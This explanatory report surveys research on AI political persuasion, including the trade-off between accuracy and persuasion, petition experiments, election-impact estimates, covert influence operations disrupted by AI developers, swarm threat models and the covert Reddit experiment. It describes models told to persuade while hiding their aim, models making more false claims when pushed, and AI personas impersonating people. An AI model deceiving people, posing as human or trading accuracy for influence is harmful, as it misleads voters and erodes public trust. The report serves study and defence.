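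The scoring method, which chose replies purely by their predicted effect on the listener, raised the number of claims in the openly available models by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. This suggests that most of the gain came from something other than extra claims, though the calculation is rough because the figure of 0.3 comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to the scoring method. The selected replies might have contained more relevant facts, or they might have been warmer or better timed.

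The result for the slowed-down AI suggests something similar. It made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made between four and five, yet they were equally persuasive. If each doubling of the number of claims added 1.3 points, the AI should have been almost 2 points ahead. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, possibly because the debaters were better at choosing claims for the person they were talking to. The 50-word limit also left the AI less room for stories and sympathy, as well as for facts.

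In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to focus on what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it well above the canvassers for using two classic sales techniques, getting them to plan how they would give and building up from small commitments to larger ones. They also found it more empathetic. But they rated it higher on all 14 such questions, which may only mean that people who feel persuaded think well of whoever persuaded them.

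Even a purely factual conversation involves some understanding of the listener. A model can draw on thousands of facts about a dam, and when a farmer says that the last reservoir ruined the fishing, it has to choose facts that address that objection. The researchers counted claims without distinguishing those that addressed a participant's objection from those that didn't. An experiment could measure the effect of choosing facts for the listener by having a model reply to some participants and giving others the same number of claims from somebody else's conversation on the same issue. If both groups' opinions shifted equally, choosing facts for the listener would add nothing. None of these studies made that comparison.

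There is good evidence so far that AI can persuade people without a psychological theory of them or personal data about them, and that presenting a lot of relevant information is effective. The evidence is much weaker on whether models can also work out what a person is like during a conversation. That skill would be modest compared with what Hibbard imagined, because the model would know nothing about each new person at the start.

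### Persuasion and accuracy

If much of the persuasion comes from factual claims, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

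The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. The scoring method also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

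The researchers estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training. It would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all the experiments, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (about 6.8) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about 0.9) were inaccurate. The AI would also make more accurate claims, about 15.8 per conversation compared with 4.7.

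The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that people can't tell which claims to ignore, so they may not end up better informed. It found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned something.

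These studies don't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the 2026 study, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The 2025 researchers also told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it simply to use information. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It is still unknown how persuasive a model that lied persistently would be.

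Rand's explanation is that a model pressed for more and more evidence eventually runs out of accurate evidence and has to start "grasping at straws", as Rand told Scientific American. This is plausible, though the experiments didn't test it directly. If it is right, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is avoidable. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the accurate share of their claims by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. A model that looked things up during the conversation might run out of true claims much later.

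An operator can spread falsehoods without intending to. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same verdict as the AI fact-checker, which is evidence against political bias in its ratings. Rand, quoted by Vanguard, thinks the models are reproducing online training data in which right-leaning material tends to be less accurate. A campaign that rewards a model for changing minds and never checks what it tells people would fit Klenk's description of a manipulator as someone negligent about reasons, even if nobody on the staff meant to deceive voters.

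Since listeners don't notice a chatbot's false claims and are persuaded by them as much as by true ones, a campaign that cares only about opinion has no reason to make its chatbot accurate. Fact-checking would catch some of the false claims, but it would miss whatever the chatbot leaves out. A chatbot that gave voters only true claims in favour of a dam would pass every fact-check, even if it never mentioned the village that the reservoir would flood.

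## From changed opinions to actions and election results

Campaigns want people to vote, donate or knock on doors, but most experiments so far have measured only what people said they thought. Two British experiments have since shown that a short conversation with a language model can also get people to act, at least when the action takes a minute and comes right after the conversation. Changing an election result is much harder, because few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot. If voters reply as rarely as they did to AI text messages in 2026, chatbots would probably change the gap between two candidates by about 0.05 percentage points, and possibly not at all.

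### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant got one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs, and chatted with a model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic, such as fluoride or recycling.

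Everyone then had a chance to sign the petition. To do so, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and press the button.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used some newer models, but it also used different instructions and two new petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that models had become more persuasive.

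The first experiment also tested other actions. People who had talked to a persuading model gave the organisation 8 pence more on average, out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. The researchers also let people earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. Clicking was the only task that required sustained effort, and it gave the weakest result, so the petition figures may not apply to something like an afternoon of canvassing.

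### What gets people to act

The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differs detectably from zero, but 15 or eight data points are too few for a strong test. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the second correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the test could have missed a fairly strong link.

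The effect of particular instructions is better evidence. In the first experiment, telling a model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while other instructions raised it by 0.07. But both increased signatures by about the same amount, 12 points for the information instruction and 13 for the others.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote instructions for eight strategies:

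- arousing empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions
- planning exactly when, where and how the person will act
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- securing small commitments first and building up to a pledge
- having the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing
- giving facts about the issue
- giving evidence that individual actions make a measurable difference
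- choosing freely among all of these during the conversation

Free choice raised signing by 23.7 points, planning by 21.2 and building up commitments by 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2. This reverses the pattern for opinions, where facts had been among the most effective techniques and psychological techniques such as deep canvassing had done poorly.

So psychology seems to matter more for action than for opinion, which slightly supports the old argument. But even the worst strategy achieved about two-thirds of the effect of the best. Much of the effect may come from being asked at all, since every persuading model tried to get a signature and the comparison group's model never raised the subject. A comparison group whose chatbot politely asked once for a signature and then talked about recycling would show how much the strategies add.

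The techniques are also general. In the 1960s, psychologists were studying how a small commitment leads to a larger one, and a campaign can use this without profiling anyone. That is closer to Dubarle's average psychology than to Hibbard's machine that knows everyone individually. A model free to choose its strategy could have adapted to each person, but its 2.5-point lead over the planning strategy could easily be chance, since each strategy was tested on only about 1,000 people.

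The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading voters and mobilising them. Mobilising a supporter who would have stayed at home gains a campaign one vote on its rival, while converting someone who would have voted for the rival gains it two, because the rival also loses one. The petition results suggest that AI may be more useful to campaigns for mobilising voters than for persuading them, although participants in these experiments did not have to remember the conversation a week later and go to a polling station.

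### Attention outside a paid survey

The petition experiments paid people about £12 an hour and excluded anyone who failed an attention check, but a voter at home will usually ignore a campaign's chatbot. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that research has focused too heavily on how much a message persuades each recipient, when its effect on the public also depends on how many people receive it.

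Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio in 2024, tried an AI telephone service. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, it called almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, but nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that described itself as an AI volunteer.

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, only 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. When the researchers compared transcripts, participants in paid surveys seemed easier to persuade or more willing to engage than the people recruited through the advert.

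Diemer's experience suggests that admitting to being an AI puts people off. But in a survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Both results could be right if disclosure mainly affects whether a conversation starts. People who have already agreed to talk for pay may not care much whether they are talking to a human or an AI.

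### Canvassers and the general election

Even a conversation may not change someone's vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and not others. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

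Lack of attention can't fully explain this, because people who talk to a canvasser on their doorstep are paying at least some attention. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard a good deal about the candidates. A few minutes with a stranger has to outweigh all of that, and any effect has to last until polling day. The best available reason to think AI would overcome these difficulties is that models are more persuasive than professional canvassers in text, but that result comes from paid participants and from policy questions.

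Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions to their estimate of zero effect. Contact long before election day had an effect when measured immediately, but it faded. Campaigns also had an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters.

In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a political organisation with canvassers, found those voters by running early experiments to see which kinds of voter responded. It then concentrated on the groups that responded, which remained persuadable until election day. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

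This shows that knowledge of the public can help a campaign a lot in the right conditions. Here the useful knowledge was who would respond, and Working America learned it by testing messages on real people, without a theory of their personalities. An AI that could run and analyse such experiments cheaply might help a campaign more than one that wrote each voter a personal message.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

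Campaigns have limited budgets, so AI persuasion also has to compete with advertising on price. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of each per persuaded voter. They started from a survey experiment in which a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on college fees for illegal immigrants. Five weeks later, both still shifted the share of supporters by about 5 percentage points.

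A video in a real campaign gets much less attention than one in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. This reduced the video's effect to 0.05 points, while the chatbot's stayed at the full 5 points. They then divided the cost of one contact by its effect.

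| Method | Cost of one contact | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper almost entirely because the comparison assumes that a video loses 99% of its effect outside a survey and a conversation loses none. If the advert kept a little over 2% of its survey effect, it would cost no more per vote than the cheapest chatbot method. At the experts' median of 14%, it would cost about $7 per vote. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. That may overstate the chatbot's cost, because someone who has chosen to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting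 for a YouTube video to start. The researchers acknowledge this difference in assumptions and call the exercise an attempt to set bounds.

Newer models would reduce the chatbot's cost, but not by enough to settle the comparison with adverts. In the follow-up study by Chen and colleagues, the models' immediate effect was about one and a half times that of an advert. That advantage is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of the effect survives outside a survey, since the experts' answers alone differ by a factor of 60.

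The estimates also show that low reach can cancel out greater persuasive power. A conversation is assumed to be a hundred times as effective as a YouTube advert, but only about one in 113 people who saw the paid offer on Meta held one. With an effect of 5 points, that works out at 0.044 persuaded voters per hundred people who saw the offer, compared with an assumed 0.05 per hundred for the advert.

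### A million voters

Suppose a million people will vote in an election, and one candidate's campaign offers each of them a conversation with a chatbot.

1. 2% of them, or 20,000 people, hold a real conversation.
2. 4% of those, or 800 people, switch to the candidate.
3. A third of the switches last until polling day, which leaves about 267 votes.

If all 267 people would otherwise have voted for the rival, the candidate gains 267 votes and the rival loses 267. The gap between them changes by about 533 votes, or 0.05 percentage points.

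The 2% is an optimistic reading of what AI texting firms report. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political said that 5–10% of people respond to its texts, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That works out to between 0.5% and 2% of the people texted. By July 2026 the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

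The 4% is the share of participants in the American experiment before the 2024 election who changed their stated voting intention. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that they moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting that candidate. Some of them may have been undecided or planning to stay at home. Winning over such a person changes the gap between the candidates by one vote rather than two, so the true figure could be as low as half of the 0.05 points.

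The last assumption, that a third of the switches survive, is based on the same experiment, where about a third of the shift in people's ratings remained after a month. Nobody knows whether vote switches fade at the same rate. A campaign could also hold its conversations in the final week, leaving less time for the effect to fade.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, and most of all with the number of people who talk to the AI.

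| Share who hold a conversation | Share of those who switch | Share of switches that last | Votes switched | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | a third | 267 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 4% | all | 800 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 10% | a third | 667 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 4% | a third | 5,333 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 10% | a third | 13,333 | 2.67 |

The 10% figure is the share who switched in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and it may suit contests with less familiar candidates. None of these figures account for the rival campaign using its own chatbot. If both campaigns held the same number of equally persuasive conversations, voters would switch in both directions and the gap would stay about the same. The figures also depend on the assumption that people who answer a campaign text are as easy to persuade as paid participants. If the average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for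 canvassers also applies to AI, every number in the last column is zero.

A change of 0.05 points rarely matters, but it could have in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, a gap of 0.009 points. A change of one point would matter much more often. Donald Trump won the national popular vote in 2024 by only about 1.5 points.

Mobilising supporters could have a similar effect. A campaign that talked with 20,000 of its own supporters would gain 533 votes if it got an extra 2.7% of them to vote. The effects on petition signing were far larger than that, but voting is harder than signing a petition, and many of the supporters who reply to a campaign's texts would have voted anyway.

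The 40% is a guess about a different kind of contact, a conversation with an AI that argues for one side. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. One voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and 40% had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information. A search summary is not a persuasive conversation, and the companies that provide summaries are not working for a candidate. For 40% of voters to have such a conversation, someone would have to turn the assistants people already use into advocates. No campaign could reach that many people by text message at current reply rates.

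### AI text conversations in 2026

Campaign chatbots were still fairly new in the 2026 midterm elections. Usually a person wrote and sent the first text, and the AI took over if the voter replied. KERA News reports that the texting company Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. Nobody knows how many campaigns used such tools, partly because many clients do not want to disclose that they use them.

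CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these bots record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots and saw them as another way of making people feel heard, although he is personally "pretty against AI." For a campaign like his, voters' answers may be more useful than any votes the chatbot wins directly, because they show which messages to test next. Working America had to collect this kind of information on foot.

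The low reply rates could rise or fall further. A chatbot that answers questions well might persuade more people to reply. But Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. One voter in Cleveland told KERA News that she sometimes got five a day. If AI makes texting cheaper, campaigns will have a reason to send even more texts, which could lead more voters to ignore them.

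### AI-made adverts in 2026

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates.

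The count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports about AI-made adverts and watch for tell-tale images, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). These methods miss adverts whose use of AI nobody notices, so the true total is probably higher. The 2024 count was probably too low as well, when fewer people were looking, so the real growth may be less than 3,000-fold. The project also counts what sponsors paid to show the adverts, which is a poor measure of how much of the work AI did.

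Unlike a persuasive chatbot, an AI-made advert doesn't answer the viewer, and most of those in 2026 went to everyone who was watching. AI made adverts cheaper to produce. In IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), the advert maker Fred Davis estimates that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. AI also made it easy to show opponents doing things they never did. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It carried an AI disclaimer, but only 27% of the adverts that the Wesleyan researchers had found by 11 October did.

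Laws requiring such labels seemed to make little difference. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a comparison by Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors. In states with a disclosure law, 29% of AI-made adverts had a disclaimer, compared with 32% in states without such a law. Some of the unlabelled adverts may have been legal. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates.

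### Whether anyone has measured an effect on votes

After the election, NHPR reported that AI-made adverts had not swayed voters, based on the opinions of political strategists who had not measured the effect. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the adverts were often too absurd to work, such as one that showed several Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse. Many of the candidates the adverts supported lost, but this doesn't show that the adverts failed. Those candidates might have lost by more without them, and candidates who are behind may be more willing to try something provocative.

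*US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (UA.News, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy suggested such adverts probably do more to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change which candidate people choose. This would fit the petition experiments, where conversations increased action mainly among people who already agreed. However, the Center's view is a judgement, and nobody has tested how these adverts affect votes.

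No published experiment on texting or adverts appears to have compared the votes of people an AI contacted with those of similar people it did not contact. Such an experiment would be difficult to run as a simple comparison of two groups. In the example with a million voters, the chatbot raises the candidate's share of the vote by only 0.027 percentage points, because 98% of people never talk to it. A simple comparison would need about 55 million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference.

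It would be much easier to wait until people reply to the first text, then randomly give half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only answers factual questions. Every participant would hold a conversation, so the expected effect would be a third of 4%, or 1.3 points, and about 22,000 people in each group would be enough to detect it. One of the larger texting firms could nearly reach that number in a single election. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to ask people afterwards how they voted, and many would not answer. Turnout would be simpler to study because American states keep records of who voted. The firms would first have to find clients willing to use the factual chatbot in half their conversations.

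## False consensus and covert propaganda

Few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot, but propaganda doesn't always need a conversation. Someone who skims the comments under a news story about a dam can conclude that most people support the dam, without replying to anyone or reading a full argument. If the commenters only appear to be independent people, this impression is a false consensus. AI makes a false consensus cheaper to produce, and AI developers have caught many operations trying to create one. Few of these operations reached many real people, and those that did relied mostly on radio stations, news outlets and popular influencers.

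### From botnets to swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) contrasts swarms of AI-run accounts with older botnets, whose automated accounts mostly repeat the same messages. The accounts in a swarm keep stable identities and remember what has happened before. They work towards a common goal but vary what they post, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. One of them might spend months in a village group discussing football and bin collections before it mentions the dam.

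A swarm would create a false consensus in four steps:

1. People take the accounts for separate, real individuals.
2. They treat the number of supporters as a sign of what their community thinks, or of what is true.
3. Some of them change their own view, or keep quiet about it.
4. Some repeat the new view, so real voices join the fake ones.

It can be reasonable to be swayed by how many people hold a view. Suppose a villager has no idea whether the dam is safe, and thinks each neighbour has a 60% chance of judging this correctly. Each neighbour who calls it safe multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five neighbours who reached that view independently would raise the odds from even to 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. But if the five neighbours are accounts run by one operator who would have praised the dam whatever the facts, their comments provide no evidence and the probability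 should stay at 50%. The villager has reasoned well, but the resulting estimate is 38 percentage points too high, even if no account made a false claim about the dam itself.

There is fairly strong evidence that AI accounts can pass for people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones.

In classic conformity experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. When actors in the room all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. They conformed far less if even one actor answered correctly, so a fake crowd should sway people most when no real person objects. But Asch's participants had to disagree with people face to face. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people conformed less when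 they answered anonymously, as many do online.

A 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how fake votes affect later ratings. On a real news-sharing site, they gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote as soon as the comments appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than comments the researchers left alone. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The experiment shows that false approval can attract real approval, though upvoting a comment is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about a political issue.

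For the last step, Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Damon Centola and others. Small online groups agreed on a name for a pictured face, and the researchers then added people who pushed for a different one. Once these newcomers made up about a quarter of a group, the whole group usually switched. But participants were paid for agreeing with each other and had no loyalty to the made-up names. If the result applies to politics at all, small communities are much more exposed than whole countries. Reaching a quarter would take 14 fake accounts in a village forum with 40 regular posters, but about 670,000 in a national debate among two million people.

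The best-known real operation had no such success. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think this illustrates the limits of human labour, which AI can help overcome. However, the study behind these figures, by Gregory Eady and others, also found that the people who saw most of the content were strong Republicans. They presumably needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump, and more or better posts would not change that unless they reached different people.

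A swarm might also do damage without persuading anyone, for example by driving a journalist or a candidate out of public life through coordinated abuse. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome being caught, because people who learn that fake accounts are common may start to distrust real ones. They say all these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and do not claim that they have already happened on a large scale.

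### Propaganda articles written with AI

The first evidence about AI and covert propaganda concerned ordinary articles. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, then had it write its own version. The 8,221 American participants rated their agreement with some of the articles' claims without reading anything, and with others after reading an article. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

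About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with a claim, compared with 47% of those who had read the original propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions and picked the best results, the AI articles were at least as persuasive as the originals. These effects are large, but most participants had probably never thought about the claims before, and those who read an article had been given it to read.

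Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a real propaganda site in *Generative propaganda* (2025). DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet but had ties to Russia. In September 2023 it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' stories, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The AI therefore saved labour without any obvious loss of quality, but neither result shows that more people read DCWeekly. The site's best-known fabrication, that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, spread widely because some American politicians repeated it.

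### The audiences of operations that developers caught

AI developers can see what people ask their models to write, and since 2024 some have published reports on the propaganda operations they find. They usually rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. An operation reaches higher categories by spreading to several platforms, then to the mainstream media, then to public figures, and Category Six involves consequences such as a change of policy. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

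OpenAI's first report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that its models had not significantly increased any operation's audience. None of the report's five operations rose above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of their content drew little or no authentic engagement. The table combines five of these nine operations with two that OpenAI disclosed in August and October 2026.

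| Operation | What it produced or ran | Category | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a minister | Batches of 50 tweets | One | No sign of real people outside the network |
| French advertising agency's fake local news | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, and over 250 commenting accounts | Two | Little engagement |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two | No sign of spread to real communities |
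| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Three | Unconfirmed |
| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | Social media posts and comments | Three, lower end | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, picked up by local news outlets |
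| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, with some fake material | Five | Comments by politicians in several countries |

The think tank in the fifth row appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The operation in the last row is one of two in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that it was the first OpenAI had placed in Category Five.

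OpenAI found that covert campaigns that got stories into established media appeared to reach more people than those built on fake accounts. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts how Russian operatives posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to plan events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Polish news report on one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from the country. Fake accounts had little to do with this success, and the operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. A separate Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in real outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

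Big audiences on social media also depended on existing followings. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes seven tweets that ChatGPT wrote from a single prompt and that six accounts then posted. One tweet got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. The account with the largest reach had over 600,000 followers, and the smallest had 827. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a Russian group posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate in the final weeks of the 2026 American midterms. A new account with few followers posted them first, and 15 suspected bots shared them. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos, which had roughly 857,000 views within a day.

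View counts can be part of the deception, so a high count doesn't always mean a large audience. The operators of the Malaysian platform were asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

The developers' reports probably understate the problem in some ways. Anthropic often bans an operator before the operation finds an audience, and it publishes only the most notable cases. Operators who run a model on their own computers don't appear at all unless they also use a commercial one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort that did both, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Social media companies could fill in some of the gaps but often disclose little. X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in October 2026 over suspected Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations but gave no detailed evidence, according to Khaama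 Press' *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts* (2026).

### How much of a swarm already exists

Covert operations have already used AI to try to fake agreement. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that generated posts and the comments replying to them. The operation also used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese game, and then a long article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash.

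Some operations have some features of a swarm. Software Plaza reports on one from 2025 that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 personas and record each one's changing political stance. Another, which Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who were apparently unaware of the deception. It also built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Of these cases, this one comes closest to Hibbard's machine that knows people individually, but nobody has reported whether the profiles made the messages more persuasive.

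| Feature of a swarm | Seen in use by late 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | Over 100 personas with recorded political views | Thousands of personas that live in communities for years |
| A common goal with varied wording | Dozens of different tweets from one set of talking points | Accounts that divide up the work among themselves |
| Adapting to people | Live conversations in a real activist's name | Constant automatic experiments on the public |
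| Little supervision | One person's largely automated fake news in Bangladesh | A whole campaign that runs itself |

No documented operation has combined all of these features on a large scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses the risk in Africa, describes mixed teams of humans and AI as more likely than fully autonomous campaigns, because effective operations still depend on local networks of people.

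The most ambitious plans on record may be those of GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described internal company documents. By their account, GoLaxy had developed a system that collects social media data, profiles people psychologically and writes messages for realistic personas that adapt as they go. It had reportedly been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied creating a bot network or doing any work on elections.

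Like Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch, the documents don't show that the system worked. People in this business have reasons to exaggerate, and CNA reports that the Russian operatives in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

### The Reddit experiment

Developers' reports can't show whether hidden AI accounts persuade the people they reach. To find out, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran such accounts on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. They chose r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them.

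The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The models wrote generic comments with no information about the poster, and personalised ones using the poster's age, gender, politics and similar details, which another model had guessed from the person's past posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' draft, 17% of the generic comments and 18% of the personalised ones earned a delta, compared with 9% for the specially trained model and about 3% for human commenters. As in the larger experiments on personal targeting, personalisation added very little.

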